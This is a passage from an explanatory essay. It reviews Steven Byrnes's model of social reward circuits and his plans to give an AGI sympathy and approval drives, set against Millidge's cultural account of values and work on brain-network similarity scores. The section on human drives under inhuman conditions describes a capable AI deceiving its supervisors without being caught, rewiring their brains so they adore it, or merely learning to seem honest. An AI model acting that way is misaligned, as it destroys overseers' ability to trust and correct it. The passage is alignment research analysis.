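| Step | What is well supported | What Byrnes adds |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting people | Animals react innately to their own species | A single flag for "thinking of a conspecific", which nobody has located |
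| Short-term predictors | Animals learn to fear things that predict harm | Predictors that can set off almost any innate reaction from a thought |
| Involuntary attention | Sudden movements draw the eyes and attention | Brainstem control over when predictors learn |
| Reading out feelings | People often sense what others feel | The brief inattention to one's own body, and the whole mechanism built on it |

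Byrnes's own confidence decreases in the same order. He considers the detectors and predictors solid and feels fairly good about the other two steps. He calls the specific social instincts he builds from them speculative and "oversimplified at best".

### Why she would return the wallet

Detecting that someone is unhappy doesn't by itself give a person a reason to help. In Byrnes's model, two further signals turn the other person's apparent feeling into a reward. One indicates whether she regards him as a friend or an enemy. The other is her physiological arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake in dealing with him. Byrnes draws this as a circuit and gives no equation, but a simple version would be:

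reward = F × A × P

F runs from −1 for a hated enemy to 1 for a close friend, A is arousal, and P is how pleased the other person seems, with negative numbers for displeasure. Suppose F is 0.5 for a stranger and A is 0.4. When she pictures the owner patting his empty pockets, P is −1 and the reward is −0.2. When she pictures his relief, P is 1 and the reward is 0.2, so she has a reason to bring it about. If the identity card belonged to a man who had once cheated her, F might be −0.5. Both rewards would change sign and the thought of his empty pockets would please her, so the same mechanism would produce both compassion and spite.

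Byrnes named the friendly version "Sympathy Reward" in *Social drives 1* (2025). He argues that the circuit also makes people want to be liked. The brainstem detectors react strongly when someone turns to face the woman, meets her eye or calls out to her, and that person is usually thinking about her then. Many of the feelings her brain rewards are therefore about her, so she comes to want people to be pleased with her in particular. He calls this "Approval Reward". His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) sets out four combinations.

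| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about her |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: she wants him to be happy | Approval Reward: she wants him to be pleased with her |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: she wants him to suffer | Provocation Reward: she wants to pick a fight |

Approval Reward can work without an audience. On the empty platform, she can imagine how people she admires would feel if they saw her pocket the cash or hand it back. Byrnes thinks such thoughts develop into pride in being an honest person. In his view, something close to a wish to look honest can grow into a concern with being honest even when no one is watching.

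Experiments with rats give the model limited support. In one that Byrnes cites, rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat. In another, rats freed a trapped rat only if they felt friendly towards it. He admits that a simpler mechanism could explain both results, since rats might just find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

If one circuit produces both compassion and the desire for approval, he also has to explain why some people have much more of one than the other. He proposes that the balance depends on when the circuit is most active. Someone who hardly reacts to a distant voice but does react to eye contact will learn mainly to want approval. Many autistic people, he suggests, react strongly to people around them but avoid eye contact because it is overwhelming, so they learn to want approval less. He predicts that thrill-seekers, who tend to have low arousal, care more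 about status relative to compassion, but he hasn't checked. Until someone does, the model can fit almost any mixture of the two drives, which makes it hard to refute. A more direct test would be to trace where the brainstem's face detectors send their signals and look for the flag there.

### Moving the drives into a machine

In his 2026 notes, Byrnes imagines a developer who already has a brain-like AGI that pursues its rewards ruthlessly, and who asks him what reward function to write. He wouldn't copy every human drive. He thinks Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward are unnecessary, and a programmer could remove them by making F positive for everyone. The AGI could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. He also sees no use for loneliness or the drive to be feared.

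An AI that had never felt spite might not recognise it in people, because in Byrnes's model people detect others' feelings with predictors that learned from their own. He therefore considers including a little spite, perhaps only during training.

Sympathy Reward would be dangerous by itself. A powerful machine that wanted only to maximise people's pleasure might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Byrnes wants Approval Reward to prevent this by making the machine take pride in respecting people's wishes.

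A machine would have to meet three conditions to have these drives. It must have concepts of human emotions that the reward function can recognise, it must use those concepts when it notices or thinks about people, and those thoughts must trigger rewards. Byrnes sees no plausible alternative to imitating biology for the last two. Ordinary software can already detect faces and speech well enough to replace the brainstem's detectors. Videos of people could train Sympathy Reward, but Approval Reward needs people who react to the machine itself, for example by thanking it for solving a problem. Developers could choose whose approval counts.

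For the emotion concepts, the alternative to imitating biology is interpretability, the attempt to work out what the patterns inside a neural network represent. The biological approach gives the machine human-like emotions, which it uses to detect other people's. In the interpretability approach, the machine learns about people by watching them, and programmers then look for the patterns inside it that represent emotions and label them. The interpretability approach requires the machine to match humans only in what it rewards, whereas the biological approach also copies the brain's algorithm for detecting what is rewarded.

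Byrnes leans towards interpretability, but he worries about keeping the labels accurate as the machine learns. Suppose programmers find the pattern that represents a person's relief and make it rewarding. If they stop there, the pattern may come to mean something else as the machine's understanding of people continues to change. If they keep supplying new examples of relief, the machine will eventually reach situations where the examples mislead it, perhaps because it has invented a drug that makes anyone look relieved. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable, but he thinks developers will mostly have to keep updating, as human societies do.

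### Human drives in inhuman conditions

An accurate copy of the drives could still go wrong. Byrnes fears that a machine might care about the wrong beings. Human social instincts always extend to family members and never to bacteria, but people disagree about flies. People also shut out another person's suffering when noticing it feels too unpleasant. A machine might care as little about people as they do about bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would tune its detectors to humans alone and rely on human concern to protect animals. This would make the machine easier to predict, but it would also build one side of a moral disagreement into its reward function.

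Another fear is that the desire for approval keeps people honest only because they might get caught. A machine far more capable than its supervisors could lie to them with no chance of being caught, or alter their brains so that they adored it. In a dialogue Byrnes wrote to argue both sides, an optimist points out that some people try to live up to the standards of a cartoon character, whom they cannot brainwash. A pessimist answers that people tend to behave badly or erratically when they have unchecked power or no social contact. Byrnes concludes that an honest motive can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if it develops in the right way.

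He illustrates this with a man who becomes a proud wine expert. The man might do this because his friends admire wine experts, or he might love wine first, come to admire other enthusiasts, and then take pride in being like them. If a machine learned honesty only from its supervisors' approval, it would probably learn to seem honest, since seeming honest earns approval. Byrnes would rather give the machine an innate dislike of confusion. It might then admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and come to take pride in doing the same. He believes his own scruples about honesty developed this way. One person's introspection is weak evidence for a safety plan, and Byrnes himself finds the mechanism convoluted.

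The balance between the drives may not last either. A machine could satisfy both by gradually shifting social norms until people accepted a life of drugged bliss. Byrnes's optimist replies that a weak enough Sympathy Reward would do nothing and a strong enough one would override every other drive, so some strength in between should be useful without taking over. This doesn't quite follow, because the machine's behaviour could switch abruptly from one extreme to the other, and the right strength could change as the machine became better at planning. Byrnes does not know what the setting should be. His favourite plan is to build a truth-seeking machine that advises people about the risks of superintelligent AI. He expects this to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

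### Values learned from language and culture

Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, thinks Byrnes is looking in the wrong part of the brain. Like Byrnes, he distinguishes innate rewards from learned knowledge, but he argues that once people have enough food and shelter, their innate rewards leave them a lot of freedom. They then decide what they should do using concepts such as honesty and fairness, which they have learned from their culture, mostly through language. These concepts come to motivate people partly because others praise those who act on them. On this account, the woman returns the wallet because she grew up hearing that honest people return what they find, and being honest came to seem good to her.

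Millidge thinks concepts that often occur together come to have similar representations in the brain, so good or bad feelings about one spread to the other. This would help explain why repeating a slogan works, and why people's opinions on logically unrelated political questions tend to go together. It would also explain how a book or a conversation can change what someone values.

If Millidge is right, engineers have less to copy. A system that learned from human writing would acquire the same moral concepts without a brainstem's anger or greed. Engineers would still have to attach its motives to the right concepts and keep them attached under pressure. The language model that changed character after training on insecure code shows how hard this is. He calls his account speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

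Byrnes objected that innate rewards still motivate a person who is warm and fed, because she still wants to impress her friends. Millidge agreed, but added that what impresses them depends on their culture. The two therefore disagree less than they first appear to. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues independently that, since early in human history, approval and disapproval have passed on norms by acting as reward and punishment. Culture would then determine what people approve of, and an innate reward would make their approval matter.

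Millidge and Byrnes disagree more sharply about empathy. In 2023 Millidge argued that empathy did not have to evolve for its social benefits, because a brain that learns to predict its own rewards will respond in a similar way when something similar happens to another person. Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things, such as tofu and feta. A brain that kept learning would soon learn that a stranger's lost wallet does not affect its own rewards. Byrnes's own model avoids this problem by stopping the predictor from learning at the crucial moment. His objection seems sound for a system that learns continually, but accidental empathy could last longer in a machine whose learning had ended.

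People can learn to care about a particular person. USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, describes an experiment in which volunteers came to care more about someone after that person's joy was linked to the volunteers' own rewards. The effect was subtle, but it lasted after the rewards stopped. Both accounts can explain this. Millidge would expect good feelings to spread between associated ideas, and in Byrnes's model, people come to see those who bring them good things more as friends.

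Which account is more useful may depend on the kind of AI engineers build. Byrnes has told Millidge that if he expected AGI to come from language models, he would probably stop studying the hypothalamus. He instead expects it to come from systems that keep learning from rewards after release, as people do throughout life.

### Building in concern directly

Some researchers program concern for others directly into an AI, without addressing how brains produce it. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) describes agents that favor plans with low expected free energy, a score that is lower when a plan is likely to bring about what the agent prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. Each agent also estimates this score for another agent, and a parameter λ sets how much weight the estimate gets. The paper distinguishes working out what others feel,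 sharing the feeling, and wanting them to do well. λ represents only the last, and the agents do not share feelings at all.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) instead links the bodily needs of simulated agents. In Keramati and Gutkin's terms, a partner's hunger would then add to an agent's own drive, so feeding the partner would be rewarding. The agent in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses its own past experience to imagine how its actions would affect others, and has an internal incentive to avoid harming them.

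A method called self-other overlap applies a related idea to language models by making a model's internal representations of itself and of others more alike. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) acknowledges that this can produce behaviour that looks aligned, but objects that the method rests mainly on intuition. The method also depends on researchers correctly identifying the two representations.

These designs show that an agent can take another's interests into account without anything like a hypothalamus. But they assume much of what Byrnes is trying to explain. The λ agents represent others as having a structure that matches their own, which makes it easier to infer what the others want, but a machine and a person would differ much more. The problem of who counts also remains, because somebody has to decide whose interests λ applies to.

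### The same kind of brain, different values

An agent with an excellent model of other people and λ set to zero would resemble some humans. Byrnes gives the example of high-functioning sociopaths. Psychologists would often speak of psychopathy, a personality pattern that includes little empathy or remorse. Byrnes says these people can correctly answer questions about honour and justice, but the answers don't move them. He bases this description partly on having known a couple of them well, which is not strong evidence by itself.

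If the description is accurate, learning a culture's moral concepts is not enough to make someone act on them. These people learned the same language as their neighbours and heard much the same moral lessons. Millidge's account can allow for them, because in it rewards have to become attached to the concepts, and perhaps other people's approval does not reward a sociopath in the usual way. But then a machine would also need to find approval rewarding, as Byrnes argues.

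Psychopathy is also a problem for a plan to copy the brain's design. Byrnes suspects it results from chronically low arousal. In the simple formula above, arousal multiplies every social reward. If A fell from 0.4 to 0.04, the woman's reward for picturing the owner's relief would fall from 0.2 to 0.02, and the cash might easily outweigh it. Every part of her circuit would still be present and correctly connected. An engineer could likewise reproduce the whole circuit, get one setting wrong, and build a machine that understood people without caring about them.

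Upbringing adds further variation. People raised in different cultures and religions have systematically different ideas about what makes a good life, though their innate drives are presumably much alike. Byrnes thinks parents have less lasting influence than they hope, because children who move away often settle into whatever suits their temperament. He makes an exception for extreme conditions, such as growing up feral or in the worst orphanages. A machine's childhood could be even more extreme. If the machine ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it could go through twenty years of experience in about a week, much of it from videos.

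Human variation therefore supports parts of both accounts. Psychopathy suggests that moral knowledge needs the right rewards to motivate good behavior, while cultural differences suggest that people with the same rewards can hold very different moral views. A machine with a typical human's drives might turn out like any of the people who have them, including some whom nobody would trust with much power. For this reason, Byrnes wants to use research on personality to work out how innate differences lead to different adult motives. Engineers would need to know which settings and experiences produce an honest person, and nobody knows this yet.

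## What do similarity scores between neural networks and brains show?

Several of the proposals above need a machine to represent things as people do. Byrnes wants patterns inside the machine that stand for human emotions, and the brain-inspired safety roadmap includes a plan to train AI on recordings of brain activity. Neuroscientists already measure how closely a neural network's internal activity resembles a brain's, and call the result representational similarity or representational alignment. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines this as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. A trustworthy score would provide evidence about Marr's algorithmic level that behaviour alone cannot.

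### Comparing tables of differences

Researchers cannot compare a brain with a network part by part, because nobody knows which units in the network correspond to which neurons. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, avoids this problem by comparing the relations between stimuli. Suppose a volunteer in a brain scanner looks at photographs of a man, a woman, a wallet and a handbag. The man and the wallet are on grass, while the woman and the handbag are in front of a white wall. The analysis has four steps:

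1. Record the pattern of brain activity that each photograph produces.
2. For every pair of photographs, calculate how different the two patterns are. A common measure is 1 minus their correlation, which is 0 if the patterns rise and fall together and 1 if they are unrelated.
3. Give the network the same photographs and make the same table from the activity of its units.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two tables.

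Four photographs make six pairs. The numbers here are invented.

| Pair | Brain | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man and woman | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Man and wallet | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Man and handbag | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Woman and wallet | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Woman and handbag | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Wallet and handbag | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The brain's differences (b) average 0.65 and network A's (n) average 0.6, so network A's score is

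r = Σ(b − 0.65)(n − 0.6) / √(Σ(b − 0.65)² × Σ(n − 0.6)²) = 0.24 / √(0.495 × 0.14) ≈ 0.91

Like the brain, network A treats the two people as similar and the two objects as similar. Network B groups the photographs by background, and the same calculation gives it a score of −0.62. Real studies use many more stimuli. A hundred photographs, for example, make 4,950 pairs.

### Predicting brain activity from network activity

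The other main measure, linear prediction, asks how well a weighted sum of the network's activity can predict the activity of a neuron or a small region of the brain:

predicted activity = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Each x is the activity of one unit in the network. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on some of the stimuli, then test the predictions on the rest. If a neuron's response always equals twice the activity of one unit minus the activity of another, the prediction will be perfect, even if no single unit in the network behaves like that neuron.

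A network usually has more units than there are stimuli, so many sets of weights would fit the first batch perfectly and then fail on new stimuli. Researchers therefore penalise large weights, a method called ridge regression. They minimise

Σ(actual − predicted)² + αΣw²

where α sets the size of the penalty. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and actual activity, or the share of the variation that the predictions explain. Brain recordings are noisy, so researchers often divide the score by an estimate of the best that any model could achieve.

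Linear prediction is a more lenient test than ordinary RSA because it can reweight a network's features. Suppose a network devotes a thousand units to backgrounds and ten to people. Linear prediction can give the background units weights near zero, but in RSA they will dominate the table of differences. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) reports that fitting networks' features to data from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of human vision, improved the match by 124%, so the networks had many of the right features but in the wrong proportions.

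### Do better networks match brains better?

In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared many networks with recordings from monkeys' visual cortex. Networks that were better at recognising objects also tended to be better at predicting the activity of the monkeys' neurons, although they had not been trained to predict it. This suggested that training a network on the right task could produce a model of the brain with little extra work. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* also found evidence that training matters, as trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance in the human data than untrained ones.

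Schrimpf and colleagues (2020) then argued for testing all such models against shared collections of experimental results and discarding the less accurate ones. Their public platform, Brain-Score, ranks networks by how well they match such results. They did not think a model of something as complex as the brain needed to be simple or easy to explain.

The trend in vision has since flattened. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, tested more than 600 networks on eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. Scores rose with more training data, more computing power and larger networks, but levelled off in every kind of recording. The group described the rise with the formula

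S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^(−α)

S is the score, X is the amount of data, computing power or network size, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. As X grows, the part after the minus sign shrinks towards zero and S approaches E, so scaling up the same training cannot raise the score above E.

The group also found that CORnet-S, a network with connections modelled on the visual system, scored well after little training, but general-purpose designs could overtake it with more. Copying the brain's layout therefore gave only an early advantage. Training networks directly on brain recordings raised scores moderately, with no sign of levelling off at the amounts of data available. But the largest gains came from using more brain data to fit the weights for linear prediction, so a score can rise because the comparison is better fitted, even if the network hasn't changed.

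Some researchers think that networks no longer become more brain-like as their performance improves. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) report that networks' strategies are diverging further from human ones as the networks become larger and more accurate. The same group draws this conclusion in a later paper, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025). Muttenthaler and colleagues also describe studies in which networks that were better at recognising objects agreed less with people's judgements of similarity. A separate dispute is whether hard tasks push networks and brains towards the same solutions at all.

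The trend has held up better in language. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, summarise earlier findings that language models predict brain activity better when they are larger, perform better or have been trained to follow instructions. Their own study used scans of 17 people thinking about 180 concepts, from "table" to "emotion", each presented in sentences, in pictures and in clouds of related words. They looked for parts of the brain that responded to a concept in much the same way in all three formats. The 15 models they tested predicted activity better in those parts, even where the response to language was weak. The match was also significant under RSA. Language models may therefore share some of the brain's organisation of meaning, as well as of words.

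### How similar is similar enough?

A score of 0.6 is hard to interpret on its own, since two people's brains do not match perfectly either. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the similarity between brains as the standard. A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. The NeuroAI Turing Test also requires that the machine's internal activity differ from a brain's no more than one brain's differs from another's.

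The researcher first chooses a measure M, such as RSA or linear prediction, and uses it to make two lists:

brain to brain = {M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)} for every pair of individuals i and j

network to brain = {M(X_m, Xᵢ)} for the network m and every individual i

The network passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the lists, and if the network is not systematically further from the brains than the brains are from one another. For example, if people's tables of differences correlate with one another at about 0.6, a network whose table correlates with theirs at about 0.6 would meet the standard.

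Feather and colleagues describe this as a test of similarity at Marr's algorithmic level. By their account, the best networks reach about 90% of the similarity between individuals in common tests of monkey, mouse and human vision. Networks also come close in the rodent entorhinal cortex, an area involved in navigation. They still fall clearly short in hearing, language and a part of the monkey frontal cortex studied during tasks that involve predicting how objects will move.

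The standard is better than comparing networks only with one another. It also treats every difference between individuals as acceptable, which matters for values. A machine could pass by resembling an average person or anyone else within the normal range.

### High scores for the wrong reasons

Network B, which sorted the photographs by background, scored badly only because of where the photographer had placed the people and objects. If both people had stood on grass and both objects had been in front of the wall, a network that responded only to backgrounds would have grouped the people together and the objects together. Its score could then have risen from −0.62 to 0.96, higher than network A's.

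Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, argue that this kind of confusion affects much of the field. They describe experiments that added a small patch of pixels to each training photograph, with the patch's position revealing the object's category. Networks learned to use the patch and ignore the object. Marin Dujmović and colleagues then chose the positions so that categories with similar activity in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex had patches close together. Networks that relied on these patches got RSA scores close to those of networks trained on ordinary photographs, while other arrangements of the patches lowered the scores. The positions made no difference to networks trained without patches, so the score depended on what the network had learned to use.

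Linear prediction had a similar weakness. In work unpublished at the time, the same networks predicted far more of the monkeys' activity when the photographs contained patches, wherever the patches were.

Psychologists usually address this problem with controlled experiments that change one thing at a time. When people see an image with the shape of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant, they usually call it a cat, whereas many networks rely on the texture. Bowers and colleagues criticize Brain-Score for discarding such information. Some of its data came from experiments that compared photographs with line drawings and other altered images, but the platform averaged the results into one number.

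They also point out that some of the rankings used little data. In 2022, Brain-Score's results for the inferior temporal cortex came from three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. Three monkeys would also be too few for the NeuroAI Turing Test to work as intended. With a symmetric measure such as RSA, three monkeys give only three comparisons between brains and three between the network and a brain. Even if the network scored lower in all three of its comparisons than the brains did in theirs, a standard two-sided rank test would give a p-value of 0.1, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Only the additional requirement that the network not be systematically further from the brains than they are from each other could rule the network out.

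Defenders of the benchmarks disputed the criticism. *Let's move forward* (2023), from the Brain-Score group, objected that the critics had offered no better model and said that the platform was adding new comparisons. Golan, Taylor and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, argued that neural networks are a way of stating many hypotheses, so the failure of one network does not discredit the rest. Bowers and the other critics answered that they had never wanted to abandon networks, but wanted researchers to build them to explain how vision works rather than to predict as much data as possible.

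Feather and colleagues reply more specifically to Malhotra and Bowers's later claim that networks match the inferior temporal cortex mainly because of how they process backgrounds. They point out that this part of the brain represents backgrounds too, so a good model of it should do the same. This is a fair answer about backgrounds, but it doesn't address the pixel patches, because the monkeys had seen the photographs without them.

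### Scores that disagree

Similarity measures often rank the same networks in different orders, which suggests that they don't capture a single property called brain-likeness. Bowers and colleagues give the example of a small network that was among the ten best predictors of one set of recordings from the first stage of visual cortex, with a score of 0.783, but scored 0.245 and ranked below 110th on another set from the same area. Across all the networks on the platform, scores on the two sets had a correlation of only 0.42. Other researchers have found that the order also changes with the choice of measure. Feather and colleagues reply that broad trends, such as which kinds of training help, are usually consistent across measures. That would make the scores more useful for comparing types of network than for deciding whether a particular one resembles a brain.

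Similarity scores can also depend more on some features than on others. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) cites research by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues showing that simple features can take up more of a system's internal activity than complex ones, which biases the scores. Suppose that 90% of the variation in each system's table of differences comes from simple features that the systems share, such as colour and size, and the other 10% comes from complex features on which they have nothing in common. Their tables will still have a correlation of about 0.9. If the systems instead shared only the complex features, the correlation would be about 0.1.

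Whether somebody has kept a promise is a complex feature that depends on what they said, what happened later and why. So a system could score very well while representing promises in a way that no human would recognise, and we could not detect this from the score.

### Forty-seven networks and ten people

In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary similarity scores can tell networks apart. They used brain scans of ten people watching three-second videos. They used a thousand videos to choose each network's best layer and fit the weights for linear prediction, and kept another 102 for the final test. Each person had seen those 102 videos ten times, which made the recordings less noisy.

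One study compared 47 networks with 19 regions of the visual cortex. The V-JEPA 2 family, which learns by filling in missing parts of videos, scored highest overall on both representational similarity analysis (RSA) and linear prediction. But some very different networks scored almost as high, including CLIP, which learned to match 400 million pictures with their captions, and VGGT, which works out the three-dimensional layout of a scene from one or more views.

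To decide which networks were effectively tied, the group repeatedly drew ten people at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recalculated the best network's average score each time. This gave a range of scores the best network might have had with a different mix of people. Any network whose average fell within that range counted as equivalent to the best, and most brain regions had several such networks.

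Twenty-six of the 47 networks did consistently score worse than the others. These all came from one family, trained on pictures of indoor scenes for tasks such as judging depth. The scores could therefore distinguish weak networks from strong ones, but often not the strong ones from each other. In linear prediction, the best networks matched or exceeded the similarity between individual people in almost every region, but in RSA they showed no such sign of having reached the limit.

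Höfling and colleagues then added a stricter requirement based on the characteristic relations between visual regions. For example, activity in one person's V1, where visual processing in the cortex begins, matches another person's V1 well and later regions less well. The group calculated a profile of these matches for each region by comparing it with all 19 regions in other people. Here is an invented, much shortened profile.

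| Compared with | A person's V1 | A network layer chosen to match V1 |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| A middle region | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| A late region | 0.3 | 0.8 |

This network matches everything in the table about equally well, whereas V1 does not, so the network is a worse model of V1 than the first row alone suggests.

The real profiles were very consistent from person to person and differed between regions. In six regions, they also resembled the brain's physical wiring, measured in 1,065 other people, more than chance would explain. No network reproduced the profiles as well as another person's brain did. Networks with the highest ordinary scores often had poor profiles, and V-JEPA 2's were particularly poor. For most regions, requiring both a top score and a top profile left far fewer candidate networks.

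Höfling and colleagues conclude that a network can predict a brain region's activity well without being a good model of how the region works. Their study covered only vision in ten people, and it did not test what causes the matches. Even so, it is strong evidence against reading a high score as proof of a shared algorithm, because networks trained on different data to do different things barely differed on the usual scores.

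### The same information, organised differently

Even a perfect RSA score would not show how a system divides the work among its parts. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) distinguish decoding from encoding. Decoding concerns what someone could read out of the whole population of neurons, such as which digit is on the screen. Encoding concerns how individual neurons respond and which of them respond alike. RSA and similar measures address only decoding.

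Part of the reason is geometric. If we treat each activity pattern as a point in space, with one axis for each neuron, we can rotate all the points together without changing the distance between any two of them. But the rotation changes what each neuron responds to. Two neurons that each responded to a single digit might now both respond to a mixture of digits.

Bertram and colleagues tested this by training small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Some had an extra training goal that pushed their units to specialise in particular digits. Both kinds recognised about 98.5% of the digits correctly. The researchers trained 20 of each and compared them with ordinary networks.

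| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialised units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Similarity in how units are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

RSA did not detect the change, but the group's own measure did because it compares how the units are grouped by their responses. The last row is the most relevant to safety, since the two kinds of network performed equally well on normal digits but differently on blurred ones. The gap is small, and recognising digits is very different from having motives, but in this experiment a hidden difference in organisation went with different behaviour in unfamiliar conditions.

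The group also analysed recordings from the retinas and visual cortex of mice. A random 5% of the neurons was enough to bring RSA close to its maximum. A network could therefore score well by matching the activity of a small part of the population, so a high score gives hardly any information about the rest.

If a machine were trained to care about people, the way its units were organised could affect how long that concern lasted. If separate units handled kindness and competence, later training might damage one and spare the other. If the same units handled both, losing the kindness might also make the machine noticeably worse at its job. RSA could give the two machines the same score, although Bertram and colleagues did not test anything like this.

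### Few scores cover the regions that drive motivation

Most of this research, including the recent studies, concerns how brains process sights, sounds and text. EBRAINS's *Test, Build, Apply* (2025), a summary of a talk about the Brain-Score platform, describes current models as decent predictors of the sensory cortices and the language network. By then Brain-Score had more than 100 tests.

| Work | Regions compared with networks | What the subjects did |
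|---|---|---|
| Gokce and colleagues | Visual cortex in monkeys, and scans and scalp recordings from people | Looked at images |
| Höfling and colleagues | 19 human visual regions | Watched short videos |
| Ryskina and colleagues | Cortical regions that respond to concepts | Read, or looked at pictures |
| Bertram and colleagues | Mouse retina and visual cortex | Were shown moving patterns and natural scenes |

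Feather and colleagues cover more topics, including navigation, movement and physical prediction. But neither they nor the others discuss the hypothalamus, the brainstem or the dopamine neurons, where the evidence for innate drives is strongest. Neuroscientists have compared dopamine signals with temporal-difference learning since the 1990s, but that tests one signal against one equation rather than comparing a network's whole activity with that of a brain region.

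The choice of tasks further narrows what these studies cover. In a commentary published with the journal version of *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), Constantin Rothkopf and colleagues observe that this research treats vision as if its only purpose were to "shout out an appropriate word" for each photograph. People look at things in order to act, and their goals affect what they look at next, but a volunteer who watches a three-second video in a scanner has nothing to gain or lose by it.

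Motivational regions are also harder to study this way. The hypothalamus is small and deep, where scanners produce poorer images, and its responses depend on the state of the body. A rat's reaction to salt changes when it runs short of sodium, so one table of differences between tastes would not be enough. Researchers would need to make a table for each state and check whether the network's tables changed in the same way, which would reveal more about values than comparing responses to more photographs.

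### What a score cannot say about values

The existing scores are evidence about how a system represents the world, which is only part of what an agent needs to have values. The people Byrnes describes as sociopaths presumably see faces and understand sentences much as their neighbours do, so a machine that matched their visual and language regions could pass the NeuroAI Turing Test for those regions. Human-like representations might make human values easier for an AI to learn, but that claim about learning needs separate evidence.

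Recordings from motivational regions would help, but the usual similarity scores would still miss one of the most important differences. Suppose a signal in the woman's brain is 1 when the owner gets his wallet back, 0 when nothing happens and −1 when a thief takes it. In a machine with the opposite values, the signal for the same events is −1, 0 and 1.

| Pair of events | Difference in the woman | Difference in the machine |
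|---|---|---|
| Wallet returned and nothing happens | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing happens and wallet stolen | 1 | 1 |
| Wallet returned and wallet stolen | 2 | 2 |

The tables are identical, so RSA gives a perfect score. Linear prediction does too, because it can multiply the machine's signal by −1. This is the same ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found in behaviour. To resolve it, researchers would have to find out what the signal does in each system, for example by strengthening it artificially and checking whether the machine becomes more likely to return the wallet or keep it.

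## Do hard tasks push networks and brains toward the same solution?

Some researchers think they can predict which systems will resemble brains before building them and measuring the similarity, because a hard enough problem has few solutions. If they are right, engineers who matched the brain at the computational level would get much of the algorithmic level without copying it. The reasoning might extend to values, if living among other agents is a hard problem and caring about them is one of its few solutions.

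### The contravariance principle

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins (2021), in the second part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, start from Yamins's earlier finding that networks trained to recognise objects also predicted activity in monkeys' visual cortex. They argue that this match would be very unlikely unless the task largely determined how a system could solve it. Their "contravariance principle" is that as a task gets harder, fewer solutions work, so any two systems that succeed are more likely to be alike.

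Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B. A network that has to tell a circle from a square on a plain grey background could look for corners, measure the bright area or check one well-chosen spot. Few of these tricks would help it tell a thousand kinds of object apart in real photographs, where the lighting, angle and distance vary. Cao and Yamins compare the solutions that still work on hard tasks to fins, which evolved separately in several lineages and differ in detail but share the features that matter for swimming.

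The principle is close to a tautology, as Cao and Yamins say, because adding requirements can't add solutions. But having fewer solutions does not guarantee that the remaining ones are alike. If an easy task has ten solutions, nine nearly identical and one very different, a harder version could eliminate eight of the nine and leave two that have little in common. The definition also leaves many tasks unranked. Some systems may be able to name objects but not return lost wallets, and others the reverse, so under it neither task is harder than the other.

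Cao and Yamins do not claim that any task has a unique solution. They also warn that animals may share a feature because they all inherited it, or because only one of several possible solutions happened to evolve. In such cases, we would have no particular reason to expect a network that learned the same task to resemble the brain.

### How much this limits multiple realizability

Philosophers have used convergent evolution to support Putnam's case for multiple realizability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains, unrelated animals that face similar pressures evolve similar traits, but their physical bases are very likely to differ. Cao and Yamins use such examples to emphasise what the animals have in common.

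The two views are compatible because they concern different levels of description. Cao and Yamins (2021), in the first part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, propose comparing a model with a brain at a level that leaves out most physical detail but keeps enough for the model to reproduce the behaviour in question. For vision, they use a network of units that each add up their inputs and apply a simple function such as a threshold. This description includes neither ion channels nor transistors. A hard task could therefore restrict the algorithm while leaving the hardware fairly open. Weiskopf (2020), in *Functional kinds in the special sciences*, defends multiple realizability on similar grounds. He argues that different species use distinct mechanisms to perform the same functions in early vision, and that this is compatible with general constraints on how minds evolve.

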